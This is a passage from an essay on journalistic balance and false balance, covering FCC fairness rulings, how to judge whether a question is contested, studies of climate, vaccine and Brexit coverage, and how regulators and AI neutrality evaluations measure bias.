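The American Security Council Education Foundation had the opposite problem in its case against CBS, because the issue it raised, "national security", was too broad. In 1979 the full D.C. Circuit held that a complaint could combine several subjects only if average viewers would see that a view on one supported or contradicted a view on another.

Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright added an objection to the study's three categories, which sorted views by whether they favoured doing more about threats than the Nixon government, the same or less. In 1972 Nixon was running for re-election against George McGovern, who disagreed with him on most major issues. If CBS had covered the two candidates equally, the "same" and "less" categories would have been about even and "more" almost empty, so the study would have classed fair election coverage as biased. Wright also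 noticed that the coders had counted a restaurant owner's remarks about the songs and dances of Chinese children as coverage of Chinese military and foreign policy. He thought a study like this could succeed on a narrower question, such as whether the defence budget should rise, fall or stay the same.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented with two colleagues, found the issue "plain as day". About thirty newspaper and magazine articles had discussed the study, and all their writers had understood what it was about. Wilkey argued that viewers had the right to define the issue they were complaining about. He also pointed out that the foundation had supplied separate evidence on Vietnam, military spending and relations with the Soviet Union, which the FCC could have examined one subject at a time. This last point is hard to answer, because the majority said that a complaint about individual issues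 could have worked.

The complaint against NBC failed because its issue was too narrow to be controversial, and the foundation's complaint against CBS failed because its issue was too broad to measure. After these two cases, a complainant needed an issue broad enough for people to disagree about but narrow enough for viewers to recognise as a single question.

### Four tests for a contested matter

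There are four obvious tests for whether a question is contested: whether the public is divided, whether the political parties are divided, whether experts are divided, and whether the answer depends on values that evidence cannot settle. The table applies each test to four questions, mainly as they stand in the United States.

| Question | Divided public? | Divided parties? | Divided experts? | Question of values? |
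|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measles vaccine safe? | A minority has doubts | Some politicians dispute it | No | No, except for how much risk is acceptable |
| How much immigration should there be? | Yes | Yes | Only about its effects | Yes |
| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | Yes | Expertise cannot settle it | Yes |
| Who won a certified election? | Often | Sometimes | No | No |

The advantage of the public-opinion test is that no elite decides which questions are contested. Stray and colleagues suggest a version of it for choosing which positions an answer should include. If an answer has room for four positions, they propose that any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population should have its position represented, whether or not that position is a good one. They argue that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy.

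This test works poorly when people are divided about plain facts. After the 2020 US presidential election, a large share of Republican voters did not believe that Joe Biden had won. Applied strictly, the test would have required broadcasters to present the winner of a certified election as an open question. Stray and colleagues avoid most of this problem by limiting their study to questions of values.

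A test based on whether parties disagree is the easiest to apply, and regulators have used similar tests. Ofcom looks at whether politicians, industry or the media are debating an issue. The FCC's 1974 policy, which Bazelon quoted, looked at how much attention an issue received from officials, community leaders and the media. But politicians can create a controversy by denying a fact or hide one by agreeing with each other, as they did early in the Vietnam War. British parties usually let their MPs vote as they like on abortion, so a strict party test could miss one of the clearest moral disagreements.

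Asking experts gives sensible answers on vaccines and elections, and it would have kept broadcasters from treating the existence of climate change as an open question. It helps much less with immigration, because economists can estimate how more immigration would affect wages but have no special authority to say how much of it a country should want.

The values test correctly treats immigration and abortion as contested, and vaccine safety and election results as not contested. But it would also treat as contested some moral questions that nearly everyone regards as closed. Whether slavery is wrong and whether women should vote are both questions of values, yet no sensible broadcaster would look for someone to defend slavery or oppose women's suffrage.

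The most workable rule is probably to treat a question as contested if evidence cannot settle it *and* a substantial part of the public disagrees about it, and to let experts decide any factual points that arise. Someone still has to define "substantial". They also have to separate the questions properly, which was the difficulty in the pensions case. For example, evidence can settle whether the measles vaccine is safe, but whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children depends partly on how one weighs parents' freedom against other children's health.

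### How AI evaluations choose their questions

Researchers who test chatbots for neutrality make the same judgement when they pick their questions. Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy issues, guided by earlier research and surveys of the problems Americans consider most important. For each issue, they searched old polls for a question that would sort people into two sides.

The researchers found three poll questions on guns: whether it was more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence (9 surveys), whether people favoured stricter gun laws (14 surveys), and whether it was more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership (39 surveys). They based their own question on the last because it was the most common and its two positions were the most distinct. This ties the issue to a debate people are having, but it also lets the pollsters' framing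 decide what the sides are. Neither side represents someone who thinks gun laws are irrelevant and wants better mental health care.

Unlike most tests, this one does not assume that every issue divides left from right. Participants' opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative. Some participants rejected the idea of two sides altogether. One complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". In Hallin's terms, that person had put vouchers in the zone of deviance, while the researchers considered them a legitimate controversy.

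Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, sort individual prompts as well as topics. They work with Forum AI, an organisation that builds automated evaluations from expert judgement, and they interviewed senior practitioners to find out where informed people disagree in good faith. Their standard for a neutral answer depends on the kind of prompt:

- "How many people immigrated last year?" is factual and needs a correct answer.
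- "Should we admit fewer?" is a question of values and needs a balanced one.
- "Write a speech for admitting fewer" asks for one side, so supplying that side is neutral and refusing is not.
- A question with a false premise needs a correction that does not overshoot.

This seems better than labelling a whole topic as contested, because most political topics contain questions of several kinds. But the experts then decide which questions are contested. When they disagree, Goldfarb and colleagues ask a larger group, and if that doesn't settle it, they take a majority vote. They acknowledge that a different panel might have set different standards. When an answer fails, they score its political lean only as left or right in American terms.

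Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, selected people rather than questions, comparing articles about 1,394 politicians from a list covering 177 countries. The articles came from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Four language models rated each article for neutrality. Under their instructions, a neutral article should not state "seriously contested" claims as facts or exaggerate fringe views, but the instructions did not specify which claims were contested or which views were fringe. The ratings therefore depended on the models' own classifications, and what a model classifies as fringe depends on the same sort of training that the evaluation is meant to check.

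### Settled in one country, open in another

A broadcaster usually has one national audience, so its regulator can take that country's debates as given, but the same chatbot answers people in Texas, Paris and Riyadh.

Stray and colleagues' 20 contested issues include the death penalty, which every member of the European Union has abolished, and whether the government should ensure that everyone has health care coverage, which no major British party disputes. A model that learned what is contested from an American benchmark would present both as open questions everywhere. Their method could produce a different list for each country, and they hope that others will try it outside the United States, but somebody has to choose the population first. If the population is the whole world, a view held by everyone in Iceland and nobody else has the support of about 0.005 per cent of it.

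The obvious alternative is to treat a question as contested if it is contested in the user's country. This would work well enough for the death penalty, but it lets governments decide what is open to debate. A state that jails people for criticising it can make almost any question look settled. WLBT's managers could likewise have defended themselves by saying they were following opinion in Jackson.

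A model can avoid part of this problem by identifying the countries where a question is contested. Someone in Paris who asks about the death penalty could learn that France abolished it in 1981, that Americans still argue about it, and what the main arguments are. The answer would be a little longer but true in both countries. There is no reason for answers to questions of fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe, to vary by country.

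Democratic principles are harder because one-party states do not accept them, so a model that defends free elections in such a state is taking a side. A developer that wants its model to defend them anyway has to choose to make an exception to neutrality and state it openly, as Parliament did in 1990.

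## When does balance mislead the audience?

Balance can leave people with a false belief even when every statement in a programme is true. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, took examples from a panel of leading American economists. Ninety-three per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. Thirty-eight per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent disagreed. The rest were uncertain.

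A programme with one economist from each side would describe the minimum-wage debate fairly. The same format would be false balance on the cost of a carbon tax, because it would show viewers an even split when nearly all experts agree. False balance can arise only where evidence bears on the question. A programme can avoid it and still include the 2 per cent of experts who dissent if it tells viewers how few they are.

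Journalists often fall into false balance because they can't judge the claims themselves. Quoting both sides is quick and looks fair. *A dangerous balancing act* describes how campaigners used this habit after Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998, on very weak evidence, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. Science reporters were mostly unimpressed, so the campaigners took the story to general reporters and urged them to report both sides. By 2000, MMR accounted for a tenth of British science stories, and journalists who did not specialise in science wrote over 80 per cent of those.

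### How American newspapers covered climate change

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known measurement of false balance, analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories it found that mentioned global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In that sample, 340 stories dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
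|---|---|
| Presented only the case that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution. From 1990, after the issue had become more political and a small group of sceptics had become regular sources, the papers' coverage differed significantly from the scientific consensus every year. Boykoff and Boykoff took that consensus mainly from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Some of the doubt was organised. A plan drafted by industry groups and leaked in 1998 proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate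 science.

An evenly balanced article from 1991 is weaker evidence of false balance than one from 2001, so the figures are weaker for the early years. In 1990 the IPCC said that natural variability might explain much of the warming observed so far, and it did not report a "discernible" human influence until 1995.

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78.20 per cent balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or compulsory ones, and judged this biased too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) agreed that journalists' descriptions of the science were a problem, but objected that the study had confused scientific findings with judgements about what people ought to do. This criticism seems right. Climate scientists can estimate the damage from emissions, but whether to compel people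 to prevent it also depends on who should pay and how much. The 52.65 per cent is evidence of false balance, but most of the 78.20 per cent may be ordinary political reporting.

In a follow-up study, Maxwell Boykoff found that the pattern had largely disappeared from American newspapers by 2006. In a 2021 study, Boykoff, Lucy McAllister and others examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. They judged about 90 per cent of the articles accurate on the human contribution to climate change, though some conservative papers did worse. Michael Brüggemann and Sven Engesser reported in 2017 that journalists still quoted people who rejected the consensus, but usually put their claims in context or criticised them.

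Reporters may be more likely to keep the old two-sided format when a politician makes the disputed claim, because they can hardly ignore a president. The medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* argues that this happened in September 2025, when news outlets treated President Trump's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. The review doesn't count how many outlets did so.

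### The BBC's difficulty with settled science

In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC. Jones thought the coverage was generally good, but found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. The BBC appointed a science editor and ran workshops for its journalists. In 2014 the Trust told the journalists to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear to audiences. Researchers call this a weight-of-evidence statement.

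The workshops didn't solve the problem. In August 2017, Radio 4's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who campaigned against climate policy. Lawson said that average world temperatures had, if anything, fallen slightly over the previous ten years, and that the IPCC had found no increase in extreme weather. Both claims were wrong, and the presenter did not challenge them. The BBC's complaints unit eventually conceded that the interview had broken BBC guidelines, and in April 2018 Ofcom found that it had also broken the broadcasting code.

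Ofcom's finding was about due accuracy in news. It did not bar the BBC from interviewing Lawson, and a presenter who knew the temperature record could probably have kept the programme within the rules. Accuracy is easier for regulators to enforce than balance in a case like this, because they can check a claim about temperatures without deciding how much airtime a minority view deserves.

A few months later, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a man who denied climate change. The question was "Is climate change real?" Read refused, and a scientist took his place. In September 2018 the BBC told its staff that they did not need to include outright deniers to be impartial.

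Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, uses the Cambridgeshire debate to explain why such programmes mislead sensible people. Most listeners can't assess climate data, but they know that the BBC is a reputable broadcaster. If it holds a debate on whether something is real, they can reasonably infer that the evidence has not settled the matter and that both guests are worth hearing. The inference is wrong, but listeners had little chance of avoiding it, so Terzian puts most of the blame on the broadcaster. A good answer from the scientist would not fully correct the impression, because the invitation made the other guest look credible. Terzian suggests that the station could have asked whether the goals of the Paris climate agreement were realistic, which informed people do disagree about.

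False balance also occurs in political reporting. Terzian cites a study by Hughes and colleagues of the 2019 British election, in which the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's main evening television news reported the claim alongside Labour's reply. The BBC's online fact-checkers had checked the evidence and found that the claim was false, but viewers had to go to the website to learn that.

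### Economists and the Brexit referendum

Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the pollster Ipsos MORI surveyed more than 600 economists for the *Observer*, and 88 per cent expected leaving to damage growth over the next five years. Broadcasters often paired an economist from this majority with one of the few who expected benefits, such as Patrick Minford. Simon Wren-Lewis and other economists complained that this made the profession look evenly divided to audiences. Defenders of the BBC replied that it had repeatedly reported what most economists thought, and that in a referendum it owed both campaigns a fair hearing.

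Both arguments have some merit because the programmes covered two different questions. Whether to leave was for voters to decide, based partly on how they valued national control over laws and immigration, so the two campaigns deserved comparable treatment on that question. The effect of leaving on growth was a question for economists, and a one-on-one debate about it gave the wrong impression unless the presenter mentioned the 88 per cent.

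Still, the economists' consensus was weaker than the one on climate change, because economists were forecasting the effects of an event with no close precedent, whereas climate scientists were explaining warming they had already measured. The choice of which forecast to report also mattered. The Treasury predicted that a vote to leave would quickly cause a recession, but the economy kept growing. Most later estimates find that Brexit reduced output in the longer run. A good weight-of-evidence statement would have specified the size of the expected damage, the period it covered, and how uncertain the forecasts were.

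### What two speakers do to an audience

Counting articles can't show whether readers were misled. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) pointed out that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, despite the balanced coverage. Experiments are better evidence because researchers can change only the coverage.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims for it, only claims against it, or an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Statistically, the belief that experts were divided accounted for the link between balanced coverage and lower certainty.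 *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a similar experiment with 320 students, found that the balanced article also made readers less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

Quoting both sides can mislead people even when they are told how many experts hold each view. Koehler gave 393 Americans the exact percentages for one of four statements from the economists' panel. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments made people perceive less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported, including the one about the carbon tax, but hardly changed perceptions of the statements on which economists were divided. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus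 statements to guide government policy.

So hearing from two speakers can make it harder to judge the level of agreement, even for people who have the true figures in front of them. The effect was small, however, accounting for about 2.8 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement that the experiment's other factors left unexplained, and 1.9 per cent for the policy question.

Koehler found the same thing with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or been lukewarm about each film, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. In three experiments, the excerpts made people distinguish less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films, by 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when people had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. But people still relied mostly on the numbers. In the first experiment, they estimated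 the acclaimed films' average score at 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them.

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a view that contradicted the consensus lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the dissenter was an expert. Emphasising the consensus reduced the weight people gave to the dissenters, according to Northwestern University (2022), where Rapp works. This is compatible with Koehler's result. A weight-of-evidence statement helps but doesn't completely undo the effect of showing two opponents.

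Television producers might try to show the weight of evidence by inviting more scientists than dissenters. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 people, nearly all students at German universities. Participants watched a mock debate about a vaccine against an invented disease, with either three guests on each side or five scientists against one denier. The debate made people less favourable to the vaccine, and outnumbering the denier did not reliably help, even when all five scientists spoke. In the second experiment, about 80 per cent of viewers remembered exactly how many scientists there had been, so they probably noticed the imbalance but did not treat it as evidence.

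A short warning about false balance before the debate helped a little. In the second experiment, it explained between 1.9 and 3.7 per cent of the remaining variation in viewers' changes of mind, depending on the measure. In the third, it again helped with viewers' intention to be vaccinated and confidence in the vaccine, but its effect on their general attitudes was too small to distinguish from zero. A scientist's direct rebuttal of the denier had a larger effect, explaining 5.9 to 15.4 per cent across the two experiments. This supports Ofcom's emphasis in the Lawson case on challenging false claims, and suggests that producers should worry less about how many guests each side gets.

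These experiments mostly used topics on which people had weak opinions or none, such as unnamed films and an invented disease. The effect may be smaller for someone who made up their mind about climate change years ago. Koehler also cites two earlier studies with less consistent results. In one, adding a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In the other, conflicting articles made people less certain about one issue and more certain about another.

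### When journalists get the consensus wrong

The main argument against leaving out minority views is that journalists may be mistaken about what experts know. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* described the 2004 newspaper study as "essentially making a case for censorship". The institute was not a neutral critic, since Boykoff and Boykoff had named it among the industry lobby groups that influenced American climate policy. But the danger that journalists will wrongly exclude a view is real even if the institute is wrong about climate change.

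A reporter who can't assess a scientific claim usually can't assess a claim about scientific consensus either. Experts may have agreed before anyone had done the important research, or officials may describe a convenient opinion as settled science. If journalists then stop interviewing dissenters, nobody questions the dissenters in public or puts their objections to the majority, so errors on both sides can last longer. People who hold the excluded view may also stop trusting the broadcaster, with good reason if the view later turns out to be plausible.

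Early coverage of the origin of COVID-19 is a good test of this argument. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not disclose that Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran a group that had funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under most suspicion. Many news organisations treated the idea of a laboratory leak as debunked, which put it in Hallin's zone of deviance. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

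In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals both remained viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19. American intelligence agencies later reached different conclusions from one another, mostly with low confidence. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided the necessary information.

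The critics are largely right about this case. Reporters merged three claims that needed separate answers: that someone had built the virus as a weapon, that scientists had altered it in a laboratory, and that a natural virus had escaped by accident. The evidence against a weapon was much stronger than the evidence against an accident. Reporters also treated a letter with 27 signatures, written within weeks of the outbreak, as representing what the whole field knew. The reversal probably reduced trust in them somewhat, although people had many other reasons to lose trust during the pandemic.

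Journalists could have kept the question open without giving the two explanations equal time. In early 2020 a reporter could have written that most virologists who had spoken publicly thought a natural origin more likely, that nobody had independently examined the laboratory's records, and that the evidence was only weeks old. Such a report would not have implied that opinion was evenly divided, and it would not have needed a correction in 2021.

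A journalist can apply the same checks to any supposed consensus. The most useful check is to ask what research the consensus rests on and whether the people who agree reached their views independently. The consensus on human-caused climate change passes easily because separate groups have tested the claim for decades with different kinds of measurement, but the 2020 consensus on the origin of COVID-19 would have failed.

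### Chatbots that sit on the fence

A chatbot can produce false balance by writing one paragraph for each side of a settled question. It can also fail on an open question by listing considerations so vaguely that the user learns nothing. Both answers look neutral, and a developer that penalizes its model for taking sides may get more of both.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to train a model not to give vague answers. They gave models matching requests about opposing political subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measured whether the model treated the two subjects with similar language and scrutiny, and another measured how helpful each answer was. A model that hedges everything does well on the first score and badly on the second, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user suggests does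 the reverse.

On training prompts that tested for slant, the researchers multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. An evasive two-sided answer got a low helpfulness reward, so its total reward was low even if it was perfectly balanced. If they had added the two rewards, the model could have received the full reward for balance without saying anything of substance.

Training on about 500 prompts of each type raised the scores of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on even treatment and from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent on helpfulness. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, scored 38.0 and 76.3 per cent. The results suggest that developers can make answers both balanced and useful. However, another language model did the scoring, so the figures partly reflect how that model assesses balance.

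This training could still encourage false balance, because neither score measures whether an answer is accurate about settled facts. For each topic, the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. That target is sensible for gun control, but if one side's answer denied that humans are warming the planet, the midpoint would resemble the coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff criticised.

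Goldfarb and colleagues similarly criticize simpler tests, because a model can do well on a questionnaire about its political leanings while still presenting false balance on settled questions. They instead turn experts' reasoning into written standards and calibrate an automated judge to apply them. When experts applied the neutrality standards themselves, they usually agreed but had a fair number of disputes, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers work with Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Neither they nor Phan and colleagues report the most useful figure, which is how often chatbots present settled facts as open.

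The experiments on human audiences suggest that a chatbot writing about a minority view should say how expert opinion is distributed and identify the minority view as such, without giving the two sides matching paragraphs. They also suggest that it should answer the minority's main claim directly, since rebuttal worked better than anything else Schmid and colleagues tried. Nobody in those experiments was talking to a chatbot, so developers would need to test this approach.

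### Does the death penalty deter murder, and is it right?

Many political questions combine a factual dispute with a moral one. For example, someone might ask a radio presenter or a chatbot whether the death penalty deters murder and whether it is right.

The first part requires evidence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that the studies could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Most had not properly compared execution with the realistic alternative, a long prison sentence, and had relied on doubtful assumptions about what potential murderers know of the risk. In a survey published in 2009, 88 per cent of the leading American criminologists questioned did not believe that the death penalty deterred murder.

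A debate between one criminologist who believes the death penalty deters murder and one who does not would exaggerate the support for deterrence. But saying that research has proved the death penalty has no effect would also be wrong. An accurate answer would say that most criminologists doubt that it deters murder, but that the studies are too weak to rule out an effect in either direction.

The second part calls for balance. Supporters may argue that some murders are so terrible that death is the only proportionate punishment. Opponents may argue that the state should never kill a prisoner, or that courts make mistakes and an execution cannot be undone. A fair answer states each argument in a way that the people who hold it would accept.

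Some facts matter to the moral argument, and these also need evidence. American courts have exonerated about 200 people sentenced to death since 1973, for example, and a supporter of the death penalty has to take that into account. But a supporter who cares only about just punishment can accept everything the criminologists say about deterrence without changing position. A survey showing that most criminologists oppose the death penalty on moral grounds would not settle the moral question either, because their expertise in crime does not extend to what murderers deserve.

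## How have broadcasters and regulators checked for bias?

A newsroom can favour one side without noticing, even when it knows which questions need balance and where the evidence points. Broadcasters and regulators have tried to detect this by counting airtime, handling complaints, studying programmes and surveying audiences. These methods often give different results because they measure different things.

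### Counting airtime

Airtime is easiest to compare during an election campaign, when the sides are known. Even then, equal time makes little sense in a British general election, because a party with a few hundred votes would get as much as the governing party. Ofcom used to keep a list of larger parties that broadcasters had to cover. Ofcom (2017) dropped the list and told broadcasters to decide for themselves, using each party's past results and current support. Ofcom gives past results more weight than polls, which makes the rule harder to manipulate but favours established parties. An Ofcom committee can order a remedy before polling day if a complaint during the campaign is serious enough.

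A referendum has only two answers, so equal time is a more natural standard. Ireland has tested it most thoroughly. Before the 1995 referendum on legalising divorce, the national broadcaster, RTÉ, gave the two sides roughly equal time in its news and current affairs, which made up 98 per cent of its coverage. The rest was short broadcasts in which campaigners spoke unchallenged. RTÉ gave campaign groups on each side ten minutes of these. It also gave a total of 30 minutes to five political parties, all of which supported divorce, so the Yes side had 40 minutes and the No side had ten.

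In *Coughlan v. Broadcasting Complaints Commission* (2000), a majority of the Supreme Court of Ireland agreed with Anthony Coughlan's complaint about RTÉ's broadcasts on a constitutional amendment. Chief Justice Liam Hamilton held that RTÉ had to "hold the scales equally" between the amendment's supporters and opponents. Justice Susan Denham thought that party broadcasts became unfair on their face once every party was on the same side, though she did not require mathematical equality.

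Justice Donal Barrington disagreed, arguing that agreement among all the parties could be a very important political fact, as it was when they all backed neutrality in the Second World War. He thought RTÉ would be entering politics itself if it arranged extra broadcasts to contradict them. This is a serious argument, but the referendum result counts against it. Voters approved divorce by 50.3 per cent to 49.7, so the parties' agreement was a poor guide to what voters thought.

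After Coughlan won in the High Court in 1998, RTÉ gave neither side any free airtime in the next two referendums, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After the Supreme Court's ruling, broadcasters came to believe that they had to give each side equal time in all their referendum coverage, and they began using stopwatches. The Observatory reports that an Irish parliamentary committee later called the situation unreal and impractical, and concluded that the ruling was mainly about party broadcasts. The committee seems right, since Coughlan had no complaint about the other 98 per cent of the coverage.

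The practice of pairing opponents also spread beyond formal campaigns. The Irish Times' *BAI says campaigning broadcasters should not be on air* reports that the regulator at the time faulted a radio programme in which a man in a civil partnership and a gay rights campaigner discussed same-sex marriage with no opponent. The journalists' union warned of a chilling effect.

The current regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has tried to stop broadcasters from balancing coverage by timing each side. Its *Guidelines in Respect of Coverage of Electoral Events* (2025) state that broadcasters need not match every campaigner with an opponent or give the two sides exactly equal time. Party broadcasts in a referendum must still give both sides equal time, however little support one side has, and a broadcaster that cannot do this must not show any party broadcasts.

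Timing each side's airtime would have immediately shown that RTÉ gave one side 40 minutes and the other ten, and nobody could have disputed the figures. But airtime figures don't show whether an interview was friendly or hostile, or whether a statement was true. They also leave out any side that nobody thought to time.

### Counting complaints

No regulator can watch everything, so Ofcom relies heavily on viewers and listeners to report problems. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) gives the results for the year to March 2026, with some complaints counted under more than one heading.

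| Subject | Breaches found | Investigations opened | Cases assessed | Complaints received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due impartiality | 1 | 1 | 1,491 | 5,285 |
| Protection of children | 2 | 3 | 680 | 2,939 |
| Harm | 5 | 7 | 4,471 | 46,408 |
| Offence | 2 | 6 | 4,558 | 48,924 |

One breach in 1,491 impartiality cases is about as rare as an adverse fairness ruling was at the FCC in the 1970s. This could mean either that British broadcasters are nearly always impartial or that Ofcom is too lenient, as Barnett believes. Many complainants probably also object to things the rules allow, such as a presenter with strong opinions.

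People who object to a BBC programme must normally complain to the BBC first. For this reason, Ofcom sent back 1,486 of the 1,648 complaints it assessed about the BBC's programme standards, and none of the other 162 led to further action. The BBC's own complaints unit upholds complaints more often. *The regulation of due impartiality* (Baxter, 2023), a presentation by an Ofcom director, reports that the unit fully or partly upheld 25 of 125 impartiality cases in five years. But the unit is the last stage of the BBC's process, so most weaker complaints had dropped out by then.

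The number of complaints is a poor measure of how biased a programme was. Ofcom's *Weekly audience report* (2026) for 14 to 20 July lists 1,074 complaints about an edition of GB News's *The Saturday Five* that had aired on 20 June. Ofcom does not explain the delay, but a campaign or a widely shared clip is a more plausible cause than a thousand people independently deciding to complain more than three weeks after the broadcast. A group with a mailing list can generate far more complaints than unorganised people with an equally good case.

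A single event can also dominate complaint totals. *More than half of ITV complaints were about one show*, by Walsh, Perkins and Modell, found that 52 per cent of complaints to the BBC in the first eight months of 2025 were about a performance by the duo Bob Vylan at the Glastonbury festival. The BBC's complaints unit found that the broadcast broke its rules on harm and offence but not on impartiality.

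Complaints are a good way to find bias that viewers can see or hear, such as a presenter mocking one side, but a poor way to find omissions, because people can't complain about a story or argument they have never heard of.

### Studying the programmes

Researchers can look for omissions by coding a large sample of programmes, a method called content analysis. The BBC Trust commissioned Cardiff University to find out whether the BBC had moved from Bridcut's seesaw to his wagon wheel, and published the study in 2013. The study, *BBC Breadth of Opinion Review* by Wahl-Jorgensen, Sambrook and colleagues, compared weekday coverage from mid-October to mid-November in 2007 and 2012. The researchers coded 500 stories about immigration, religion and Britain's relationship with the European Union, recording who spoke and what views they expressed.

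The range of opinion had widened slightly, but the researchers found no clear statistical evidence of a new approach. Party politicians dominated the coverage, and their dominance of stories about Europe had grown. For example, a *Today* report from November 2012 on David Cameron's threat to veto the EU budget quoted politicians on whether he was negotiating well. Listeners heard how the parties disagreed about tactics but little about the wider arguments over EU membership. In immigration stories, the BBC often presented politicians' statements as facts.

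The study also found that the governing party got more coverage than its main rival in both years, but the Conservatives' lead in 2012 was notably larger than Labour's in 2007. This could reflect bias, or the government could have been making more news. The study notes that the two governments were at different stages of the electoral cycle. Counting can show that a gap exists, but someone still has to set a baseline by deciding how large a fair gap would be. The study of CBS's national security coverage had a similar problem.

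Critics objected that some of the Cardiff academics had worked for the BBC, including Richard Sambrook, who had run its UK news operation. The university's journalism school, JOMEC, replied that it had won the contract through competitive tendering and that Sambrook had left domestic news in 2004, before either sample. His departure date answers the charge that he was judging his own work, but former BBC staff may still share the broadcaster's idea of what is normal.

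The BBC later used expert reviews, which are better at finding shared ideas of that kind. In March 2022 it commissioned the economist Andrew Dilnot and the journalist Michael Blastland to examine its coverage of tax, public spending and government debt. A group of economists had complained about reports that compared government debt to a household's. According to Press Gazette, Dilnot and Blastland interviewed BBC staff and outsiders and commissioned audience research.

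The reviewers found much to praise in the BBC's economic coverage and no systematic political bias, but they also found "gaps and assumptions" that could make it seem to favour particular positions. BBC News' *Review of BBC economic coverage finds concerns but no systematic bias* quotes them as saying that "curiously these lean left and right". According to the Jersey Evening Post, some reports seemed to assume that more public spending was good, and others that tax cuts were good. The reviewers also asked why the BBC covered income tax so much more than VAT, a sales tax, when people in many areas pay more VAT.

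The household comparison is an example of this. Unlike a family, which has to repay its debts within a working lifetime, a government can keep replacing old loans with new ones. A reporter who describes the national debt as a maxed-out credit card makes spending cuts sound unavoidable, even if they vote for a party that opposes cuts. The reviewers thought too many journalists had a weak grasp of economics, which would explain such errors better than party loyalty does.

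Madeleine Sumption's review of the BBC's migration coverage, published in May 2024, reached a similar conclusion. She spoke to more than 100 people, according to The Independent's *Independent review on BBC's migration coverage finds 'risks to impartiality'*. BBC News' *BBC migration coverage* reports that she found no consistent bias, but that she did find risks to impartiality "in multiple directions" and that the BBC often told migration stories through a "narrow political lens". The Cardiff researchers had made much the same criticism eleven years earlier.

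Giving each side equal time does not correct an assumption that both sides share. If the guests on a programme about the budget come from two parties that have both promised to cut the debt, they are unlikely to question whether it needs cutting. An economist reviewing the programme might notice this omission even if both sides had spoken for the same amount of time.

The reviews are limited because the BBC commissioned them and they relied on the judgement of a few experts, who have their own assumptions. They explain convincingly why errors happen but give no reliable figure for how often.

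### Asking the audience

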